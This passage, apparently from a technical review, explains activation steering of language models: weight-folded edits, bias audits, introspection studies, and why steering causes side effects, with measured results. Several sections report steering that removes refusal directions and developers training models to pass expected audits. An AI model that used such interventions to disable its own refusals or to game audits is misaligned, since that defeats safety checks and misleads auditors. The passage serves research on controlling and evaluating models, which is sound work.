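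Other researchers start with the steering vector and calculate a weight update from it. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) uses a matrix's average input to construct an update that moves inputs in the steering direction on average. *WAQS* (2026) makes the steering step depend on the input by moving activations along the gradient of a quadratic function. That gradient is linear, so the operator can fold the step into the weights as one matrix and one constant.

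All these methods still require the weights, and they make the steering less flexible. An operator with a hook can change α for every request, whereas a weight edit applies the same strength to every request. The choice of strength still matters just as much. In one test on MATH-500, Astra's edit alone scored 52.1%. When Syed added a larger trained edit of his own, the combination scored 49.7% with his edit at full strength, 62.2% at half strength and 59.8% at a quarter.

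Later training can also undo the steered behaviour while leaving the edit in place. Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brevity in the weights of five open models, which cut the average answer to a request for a brief summary from 108 to 61 tokens. After fine-tuning on general instruction data, three Llama models kept the full effect, Qwen3-14B lost about 70% of it, and SOLAR-10.7B's answers returned to their original length. Across all the team's experiments, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the weight edit, so the models that lost the effect must have recovered their old behaviour in some other way. Steering therefore needs to be tested again after a model is fine-tuned.

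### What outsiders can't test

A developer that holds the weights can steer its own closed models at any time, including before release. Outside researchers and auditors mostly have to work on open models.

Cyberey and colleagues use access to a model's internals to audit it for bias. To audit a credit-scoring model, the auditor first sets a requirement, for example that predictions must not depend on the applicant's gender. The auditor then builds a gender vector from separate texts, which need not concern credit, and steers the model in both directions as it processes each applicant's profile. The model meets the requirement if the average sensitivity of its risk predictions to this steering stays below a small threshold. Cyberey and colleagues warn that text-based tests, the only kind a public API allows, depend heavily on their wording, and that developers may train their models to pass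 the tests they expect.

An auditor can do this kind of audit without the weights, as long as the provider lets them read and change activations. A service like NDIF's could offer that access for a closed model, but the terms could still rule out some tests. Ember's filter removed the harmful features that a safety auditor would most want to test, unless Goodfire approved a request. Anthropic's trial terms, read literally, would have forbidden testing whether steering can disable Claude's refusals.

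Research on introspection, a model's ability to detect and report its own internal states, shows what happens when outsiders lack such access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added representations of known concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models about their internal states. The models sometimes noticed an added concept and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

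In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question this interpretation. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of the input text. A model that reports an injected concept may therefore have detected only that something is odd, without any specific awareness of its own activations.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this work and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. But he can't rule out introspection in the most plausible candidate models, because nobody outside the leading companies can run the experiments on them. He thinks it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

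## Why does adding one direction change unrelated behaviours?

White-box access lets an operator add a vector at an exact layer and token, but not confine its effects to the target concept. Other behaviours change too because of the layout of the network, the overlap between concepts, the rescaling inside each layer, impurities in the vector and the nonlinearity of the later layers.

### Every later layer reads the same stream

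A model has no separate channel for each concept, so the altered residual stream also reaches the components that track grammar, the language of the conversation or the numbers in a sum. Operators also usually add the vector at every token, whether or not the concept is relevant there, so a vector for politeness enters the stream at the "17" in an arithmetic problem just as it does at "Dear Sir". (Conditional steering tries to avoid this.)

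This much follows from the architecture and needs no experiment. Attention shows how it can do harm. An attention component decides how much to read from each earlier token by multiplying a query vector q, which it computes from the current token's stream, with a key vector k from the earlier token. If the component's weights turn v into u, and we ignore rescaling and any change to the keys, steering changes the score from q · k to

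q · k + α(u · k)

The added term differs from one earlier token to the next. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 3 and 1, which gives them 88% and 12% of the attention. If u · k is −1 for the first and 1 for the second, steering with α = 1 adds these values to the scores, so both become 2 and the tokens get equal attention. This shift may make the model miss the word that mattered, even though it has nothing to do with politeness.

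*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) gives direct evidence that steering vectors contain such a part. Its method removes the components that most strongly divert attention. These made up a small fraction of the vectors' length, and steering kept over 95% of its effect without them. Much of the diversion therefore seems to be an avoidable by-product.

### Directions overlap

A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. Models appear to represent many more concepts than that, which is called superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates it with three neurons: the first two firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". The vectors for these concepts are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the cosine between any two of them is 0.5. With three neurons, this code represents no more concepts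 than using one neuron per concept, but 100 neurons have 4,950 pairs, each of which could represent a concept.

The cost is that moving along one direction also moves the state along others. If f is the unit direction of some other concept, the state's reading on it is f · h. Steering with a unit vector v changes this to

f · (h + αv) = f · h + α(f · v)

and f · v is the cosine between the two directions. If it is 0.2, adding 10 units along v moves the reading on f by 2.

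Crowding alone produces much smaller overlaps than this. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the same 10 units would move the reading by 0.16. The large overlaps occur between related concepts. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured the overlaps between vectors for the Big Five personality traits. The cosine was 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, but only 0.04 between extraversion and conscientiousness.

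*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from this overlap. If steering changes the state from h to x, the collateral damage is the average of (f · (x − h))² over all the other concept directions f. When concepts cluster, steering towards a cluster changes many readings at once, so two changes of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a model, so the team estimates the clustering from the model's activations on ordinary text.

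On six benchmarks with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy fell as this measure rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. The correlation is limited evidence, because stronger steering would raise almost any measure of disturbance while lowering accuracy. Better evidence comes from comparing two methods that both keep the stream's length fixed. The method that took the clustering into account preserved the model's performance and steered more successfully than the one that ignored it.

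Overlap between steering vectors, which is easy to measure, also predicts some side effects on individual traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also raised carelessness, a correlated trait, 18% as much as it raised nervousness. But Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* and found that the similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another, so most of the interference must depend on something else.

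### Rescaling shrinks everything else

Before an attention or feed-forward component reads the residual stream, the model rescales a copy of it. Many current models use RMSNorm, which computes

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ √d · h/‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and g is a learned list of numbers that multiplies the result entry by entry. As *Angular Steering* (2025) points out, the first step gives every state the same length, √d. A component therefore receives the proportions of the state but not its overall size, so enlarging one part of the state shrinks the rest.

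Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the original state and r times as long. The new state is √(1 + r²) times as long as the old one, so after rescaling the original part keeps

1/√(1 + r²)

of its size. That is 98% at r = 0.2, 71% at r = 1 and 20% at r = 5. The same happens when the vector isn't at right angles. In the three-number example from the start, steering changed the stream from (3, 1, 0) to (6, 1, 0). The second number is still 1, but once the stream is scaled to length 1 it falls from 0.32 to 0.16.

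Later components also lose influence. They receive inputs of the usual size and produce outputs of roughly the usual size, but those outputs are now added to a longer residual stream vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that R(α) stays bounded as α grows without limit. The token scores therefore approach those the model would compute from the rescaled steering vector alone, and in the limit the prompt no longer affects the answer.

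The calculation is exact, and experiments confirm that rescaling affects steering. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors added at layers 23 and 24 of a Qwen mathematics model worked less well than vectors added at neighbouring layers. Adding the vector just after the rescaling step at the start of layer 25 removed most of this gap.

Rotating the stream towards the concept while keeping its length fixed does not avoid the problem, because a state that reaches a cosine of γ with the steering vector has only √(1 − γ²) of its length left for everything else, which is 71% at γ = 0.7. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested such rotations on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first confirmed that the stream's direction encodes concepts. A simple classifier recognised truthfulness, sentiment and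 toxicity about as well from the direction as from the full activations, while one given only the length did little better than chance.

However, making the rotated state slightly longer was safer than keeping its length fixed. At γ = 0.7, a 20% increase gave the lowest perplexity in every test, and modest increases cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length leaves more room for other features. The next component can't benefit directly, because rescaling gives it the same input either way. The benefit must arise further on, where the longer state has more weight relative to what later components add.

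But rescaling can't explain side effects at low strengths. Ong and colleagues used relative strengths of at most 0.1 on their two Gemma models, so the part of the original state at right angles to the vector kept at least 99.5% of its size, yet side effects were still common. They also steered in random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength. A random vector shrinks the rest of the state as much as a steering vector of the same length, but judged scores moved by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Their Qwen model needed relative strengths of up to 0.8, at which that part keeps only 78% of its size, so rescaling may have contributed more there.

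### The vector contains more than the concept

A steering vector computed as a difference of means captures every systematic difference between the two groups of texts. If the polite examples are also longer and more often formatted as letters, the vector pushes the model towards longer text and letter format as well as politeness.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a direction for age built from pairs such as a young woman and an old man. Steering an image generator along this direction changed the person's gender as well as their age.

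The same can happen with a property as minor as an answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures on a task with two labels, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the failures fall mostly on one label, the two groups differ in label as well as in reasoning quality. The vector then pushes the model towards a particular label, which raises its score on a test where most answers have that label and looks like better reasoning. A vector built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, had the same problem.

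*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the most direct test, in which researchers deliberately skewed the data towards one topic. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics and built two data sets of equal size for each concept. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The researchers then computed each vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's mean.

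With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849. Adding 10 units of this vector moves the activations 8.5 units along the topic direction and 5.3 units in all other directions combined. The overall steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers removed the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic component had caused the loss. This combined score doesn't show how often the model drifted to the planted topic.

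Ordinary contrast sets are less skewed than this, but they probably never produce a vector that represents only the target behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun built vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions yet worked about equally well, so each must contain much that the behaviour doesn't require. Some of this extra content is harmless. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a random direction at right angles to the vector made a negligible difference when steering formality, politeness or sentiment. The extra content matters when it lies along a direction the model uses, such as one for topic or answer labels.

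More careful examples help only where the two properties can be separated. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used separately written examples of warmth and sycophancy, but some texts showed both anyway. Even after the two vectors had been separated geometrically, the paper had almost no examples that were warm but not sycophantic. With so few of these texts to average, a difference of means has little data for isolating warmth.

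### Effects need not add up

Two changes to a model's activations can together have an effect that neither has alone, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), and h₁ and h₂ both start at 0. Adding 1 to either leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to both raises it to 0.5. A steering vector that seems harmless in testing can therefore have a side effect when the operator combines it with a second vector, or when a user's prompt produces the other change.

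It is harder to show that nonlinearity causes the measured side effects. Ong and colleagues found that in 18–26% of the behaviour pairs where both effects were statistically significant, steering towards the first behaviour raised the second, but steering towards the second lowered the first. Nonlinearity could explain this asymmetry, but a linear model can also produce it if the direction that causes a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers detect it.

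Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the later layers detect A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1). Steering towards A raises the reading for B by 0.5, and steering towards B lowers the reading for A by 0.5. These side effects occur even though everything in the example is linear and the two steering vectors are orthogonal.

Ong and colleagues' method for predicting side effects is linear and keeps the two kinds of direction separate. They also found that the relationship between strength and behaviour curved only slightly while the text stayed coherent. The layers are certainly nonlinear, but the contribution of this nonlinearity to side effects at moderate strengths is an inference and may be small.

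### Why orthogonal vectors don't solve the problem

If overlapping directions cause interference, an obvious remedy is to make the vectors orthogonal, meaning at right angles. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.2, the operator can replace v_B with

v_B′ = v_B − 0.2v_A

Adding v_A then no longer changes the reading on v_B′. Repeating this for each vector in a list in turn is called the Gram–Schmidt procedure.

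The correction removes only the overlap. The operator still adds the vectors at every token, and at the same strength the rescaling is just as severe. A contaminant such as length stays in the vector unless the list includes a direction for length. The correction also applies at one layer, and *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly orthogonal at one depth and strongly opposed at another.

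Removing the overlap changes the operator's vector for B but not how the model detects B. It also leaves v_A unchanged, so steering with v_A alone produces exactly the same side effects as before.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested the remedy on Big Five vectors in two models of about 8 billion parameters, one Llama and one Mistral. They steered towards and away from each trait while the model answered a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini rated all five traits from 1 to 5. The strictest of their five methods adjusted all the vectors together until every cosine between them was below 10⁻⁸. The table shows the difference in the Llama model's ratings between steering towards a trait and steering away from it.

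| Steered trait | Effect on it, original vector | Largest side effect | Effect on it, orthogonal vector | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
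| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Even with every overlap removed, the openness vector raised extraversion by 3.0, slightly more than it raised openness. On average, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 in the Llama model and from 2.6 to 2.2 in the Mistral model.

The results show that the remedy works poorly, but not how much of the original interference came from overlap. Adjusting all the vectors together makes them orthogonal to each other but not to the original directions. For example, if vectors A and B start 60 degrees apart, each turns by 15 degrees, which leaves the new A 75 degrees from the old B. The cosine between those two is 0.26, about half the original 0.5. The ratings also can't differ by more than 4 points, so effects near 3 may be close to a ceiling that hides some improvement. And GPT-4o-mini may rate a person as outgoing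 just because they seem open.

Orthogonal vectors also seem to make the text worse. Bhandari and colleagues report that fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering towards extraversion, although the 4.9 comes from their earlier paper, not the same run. They think the shared part of the vectors, which orthogonalisation removes, helps the model write fluently.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* likewise reports that the Gram–Schmidt procedure removed the overlap between trait vectors but hardly changed behaviour. The Big Five vectors were already almost orthogonal, so there was little overlap to remove. The vectors for a looser collection of traits overlapped considerably more.

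Orthogonal vectors are more useful when an operator wants to add several at once. If the vectors for extraversion and openness have a cosine of 0.68, adding one unit of each moves the stream 1.68 units along each, because each vector also supplies part of the other. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), adding the original vectors raised perplexity sharply before the personality changed much. Vectors trained one after another to be less correlated changed the personality while perplexity stayed low. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* also recommends orthogonal vectors for steering several traits together, but acknowledges that they don't eliminate the interference.

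## What side effects have been measured?

Operators have to test for the side effects of steering, because knowing why they occur isn't enough to predict which ones will. Almost any behaviour might change, so a thorough search takes many tests. The early studies checked only a few behaviours.

### Early tests

In October 2024 Anthropic tested 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet. It steered the model at nine strengths, from −20 to 20 on its own scale, and tested it on general knowledge and medical research questions. For all 29 features, accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

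Even inside the usable range, some features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. As the strength rose from −5 to 5, a feature active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9 points. Anthropic concluded that the texts on which a feature is active don't reliably predict the effects of steering with it.

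Some of the broad effects were beneficial. Two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the main test. But Anthropic studied only 29 features out of millions. It also estimated the model's answer to each question from only ten samples, so the smaller effects could be noise.

Researchers have paid less attention to the abilities a model loses under steering than to changes in its opinions. In 2024 a group of steering researchers complained that many papers either didn't measure lost abilities or measured them in ways that understated the damage. It asked researchers to report scores on short versions of standard benchmarks, along with perplexity on high-quality text. Cooper Stickland and colleagues had earlier found that steering could, in some cases, worsen answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation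 used to train the model.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports all its side-effect measurements in one place, mostly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At a steering strength of α = 20, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Neither change was statistically significant. But with 1,000 questions per test, the MMLU drop is about one standard error, so the test could easily miss a real loss of two points.

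The paper also measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The steering vector gave 0.076 at α = 20, and a matched random vector gave 0.041. More than half of the change may therefore come from adding any vector of that size.

### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours that matter in deployed assistants, such as asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. In three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), they then steered one behaviour at a time and measured all the others.

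A side effect shows up only in responses where the affected behavior could occur. A poem, for example, won't reveal a change in how often a model writes unit tests. The team therefore used 16 prompts of each of six kinds: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests.

To avoid counting broken text as a change in behaviour, they looked for the widest range of strengths for each vector at which every sampled answer stayed coherent. The unsteered model's perplexity on the answers could rise by no more than 20%, and the answers couldn't be too repetitive. The team generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths across this range, for a total of 1,920 answers per behaviour and about 128,000 per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on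 all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4, producing more than eight million ratings for each steered model.

To measure a side effect, the team fitted a straight line to each prompt's ratings against steering strength. They averaged the slopes over all prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the strength range. For example, if the empathy rating rises by 3 points per unit of strength and the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05, the side effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points. This is the difference between steering fully away from a behaviour and steering fully towards it, so steering in only one direction should have about half the effect.

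The team counted a behaviour as steerable only if its vector reliably changed that behaviour's own rating. They corrected for the thousands of comparisons, so no more than about 5% of the reported side effects should be false positives.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable behaviours | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
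| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering one behaviour changed between a third and a half of the others, though usually only slightly. The number affected varied widely with the behaviour steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

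The largest side effect in that model came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers unsurprisingly cut the use of examples, by 0.92 points. Steering towards secure code raised initiative by 0.92 points, but the judge's definition of secure coding includes adding defences without being asked, so the two ratings partly measure the same thing. Such overlaps don't seem to account for the overall result, since similar wording in the judge's instructions for different behaviours explained only a few per cent of the variation in side effects.

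The measurements are fairly repeatable. When the team split the prompts into two halves, the side effects ranked similarly in both, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second AI judge, from another model family, agreed closely with the first on the answers it re-rated. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings met the team's standard for agreement on only four. The study is therefore better evidence that an AI judge can detect the changes in the answers than that users would notice each one.

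### One pattern behind most of the change

Many of the side effects were part of a single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, which explained about 64% of the variance in side effects in all three models. When initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase together, minimal answers and punchy advertising copy decrease, and vice versa.

In this kind of pattern, the predicted side effect of steering one behaviour on another is the product of two numbers: how strongly steering the first behaviour pushes the model towards elaboration, and how strongly the second responds to that push. If a vector has a push of 2, and the use of examples has a response of 0.4 and punchiness a response of −0.3, steering with that vector should change the use of examples by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points and punchiness by 2 × −0.3 = −0.6 points. An operator who steers towards almost anything that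 makes answers fuller will probably also get more initiative and more examples. Cho and colleagues found a similar side effect in the other direction, where making a model more concise also made it seem less expert.

The team adjusted the ratings for length in case the judge favoured longer answers, and the pattern remained. Each vector's effect on length alone explained at most 19% of the variance. In answers written without steering, the strongest pattern among the 67 ratings explained no more than 10%, so these behaviours don't normally vary together this much.

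The pattern accounts for most of the large effects but not for many of the smaller ones. For about half of the significant side effects, it leaves most of the change unexplained. This was generally true of the safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, so knowing that a vector makes Gemma's answers longer is little help in predicting whether the model will still refuse dangerous requests. In Qwen, the safety behaviours followed the pattern more closely. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) likewise links unintended effects across categories of behaviour to small sets of shared directions.

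### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

The cosine between two steering vectors is easy to compute before steering but predicts side effects poorly. When Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviours they had left out of the fit, it explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Adjusted versions of the cosine explained at most 23%, but the best version differed between models, and the team could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

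In 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A plausible explanation is that an answer covering every aspect of a question also covers its doubtful parts, whereas an answer that focuses on doubt may leave other aspects out. Retests confirmed the opposite signs in 39 of 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

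No similarity measure can predict such a pair correctly, because the similarity of A to B is the same as the similarity of B to A:

s(A, B) = s(B, A)

The cosine, like every symmetric refinement of it, gives the same prediction for the effect of steering A on B and the effect of steering B on A. If steering A raises B by 0.3 points and steering B lowers A by 0.2, any prediction other than zero has the wrong sign for one of the two effects.

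Still, at least 74% of the mutual pairs had matching signs, so a symmetric measure could in principle do much better than 23%. The cosine is also limited because it compares two vectors at the layer where the operator adds them, but a side effect depends on how later layers process one of those vectors.

Several teams cited by Ong and colleagues have found that steering a model toward harmless goals can weaken its refusals. Some researchers check for this risk by measuring the cosine similarity between a new vector and the model's refusal vector. In all three models tested, this similarity did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusals. A low similarity is therefore not evidence that a vector is safe, and operators need to test refusals directly.

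### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues designed a forecast that starts with 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers, depending on the model. For each answer, they record the judge's 67 ratings and the activations both at the layer where they would add the vector and four or five layers later.

They fit two things to these data. The first is a probe for each behaviour, a list of weights r whose dot product with the later activations predicts the rating. The other is a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast for a steering vector v is then

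forecast = (Wv) · r

Here Wv estimates what the added vector has become by the later layer, and the dot product estimates how that changes the rating. A positive forecast means steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one means steering should weaken it.

Suppose the steering vector v is (1, 0) and the probe for another behaviour is (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2, so steering should strengthen that behaviour. But if the layers in between turn v into (1, −0.5), the dot product becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and steering should weaken it. Forecasting how steering the second behaviour affects the first requires a different vector and a different probe, so that forecast can have the opposite sign.

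The method needs 60 to 100 times fewer answers than the full set of measurements. It also works for behaviours that the team couldn't steer, because a probe only has to detect a behaviour in ordinary text.

To test the forecast, the team left out one behaviour at a time and predicted its side effects. Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, the predicted direction was right 68% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50–58% of the time. The plain cosine was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and its difference from the forecast wasn't statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it can be used for behaviours that have no working vector of their own, which the cosine requires.

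The forecast also ranked side effects better than the cosine did. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Measurement noise limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.8 to 0.9. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes detected reliably.

The size of a side effect is harder to forecast than its direction. Some behaviours change a lot no matter which behaviour the operator steers. The affected behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5–15%. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity identified the largest side effects more accurately than the forecast did, but this requires having already measured many side effects. The top tenth of forecasts included only about a fifth of the largest effects, though the forecast direction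 was right for at least 90% of those.

Ong and colleagues overstate their results when they call side effects "remarkably forecastable". The method can help an operator decide what to test first, but it misses too much to replace the tests. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the team steered the models and applied the same probes to the real change in activations, the rankings improved only slightly or not at all. Probes refitted to steered activations reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, so the probes trained on ordinary text are probably inaccurate on the unusual activations that steering creates.

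### Side effects on safety tests

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to reduce refusals, hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and social bias. It then used existing safety and reasoning tests to measure changes across 18 data sets. Two of its five steering methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the activations, while CAA, PCA and LAT add one.

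The team summarised the side effects as a root mean square over all the data sets outside the steered category:

side effects = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out and gives large changes more weight. For example, changes of 1, −1 and 10 points give 5.8, while their ordinary average is 3.3. The table shows the results in percentage points, combined across methods and models.

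| Measured category | Steered towards fewer refusals | Steered towards fewer hallucinations | Steered towards less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviour was the most vulnerable category, with losses of up to 76%. It covers sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The table leaves out political views because a shift to the left or right does not count as harm. Steering against hallucinations shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

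Of the 990 changes behind the table, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones were larger on average and made up 84.3% of the total squared change. Unusually, steering against refusals mostly improved honesty and factual accuracy.

Steering against bias had small side effects partly because it achieved little. It never closed more than 20% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, whereas DIM and ACE usually closed more than half of the gap when steering against refusals. The team also rejected settings that changed the models' next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Without that filter, the side effects of steering against refusals or hallucinations often more than doubled.

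The low figures for reasoning are encouraging but cover only a narrow kind of reasoning. The models answered these multiple-choice questions with a single token, so errors that build up over a long solution couldn't appear. Siu and colleagues also found little change on a test with long documents, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 26.1% on that test without steering, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score had little room to fall.

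Side effects also depended on the method, even when the aim was the same. When the team steered Llama against inventing facts, PCA made it contradict supplied texts less often, while CAA made it do so more often. Results from one model apply only partly to another. Ong and colleagues saw the same pattern of elaborate and terse answers in all their models, but the behaviours with the most side effects differed from model to model. An operator who changes the model or the method therefore has to measure the side effects again.

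### When the target score hides the side effect

Steering can also appear to work because of a side effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, presented at a 2025 ICML workshop, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

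An overall score can hide this difference. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences with 50 stereotyped endings, 30 non-stereotyped ones and 20 that make no sense in context. Steering turns 15 of the senseless endings into non-stereotyped ones and changes nothing else. The stereotyped share of the sensible endings falls from 50 out of 80 (62.5%) to 50 out of 95 (52.6%), so the model looks less biased even though it produces as many stereotyped endings as before.

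Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. If this holds more widely, it is a serious problem, because nearly all the models that people use are fine-tuned. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) argues for scoring separately whether steering changes the target property and whether it changes other properties.

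All these studies look for side effects that researchers thought of in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search without a fixed list. The method compares the original and altered models' answers to matched prompts, describes how they differ, and uses statistical tests to discard differences that could be due to chance. It distinguished large interventions from subtle ones and rarely reported side effects when there were none. But it missed a real effect when the prompts didn't bring it out, so the search still depends on choosing prompts where the unexpected behaviour can appear.

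## What happens to the output as the strength is raised?

Doubling a steering vector's strength may not double its side effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicted how the output should change with strength by analysing a simplified model that they could solve exactly, then checked the predictions on eleven real models.

### A simplified model

The simplified model has no layers. It stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the token scores. Training can set each h freely, which assumes that a large network could produce almost any vector it needed. Steering adds αv to h just before the multiplication, so the model leaves out both rescaling and R(α), the changes that steering causes in later layers.

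The training data are just as artificial. A concept is a set of tokens, such as the lowercase letters, and no token belongs to two concepts. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, although the next token may come from another. A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other contexts. In real text, a sentence can express several concepts, and few concepts correspond to a fixed list of words.

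Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. This is a safe assumption for such simple data. When they trained a model of this kind, it reached a cross-entropy of 1.3318, where the lowest possible value was 1.3317.

Under these assumptions, steering changes the probability of each token z by a simple rule:

new p(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the results by their sum gives the probabilities. M(z) is the average of log p(z) over contexts with the target concept, minus its average over contexts without it. A token with M = 1 is typically about 2.7 times as likely in contexts with the concept as in those without it. Tokens that belong to the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or less.

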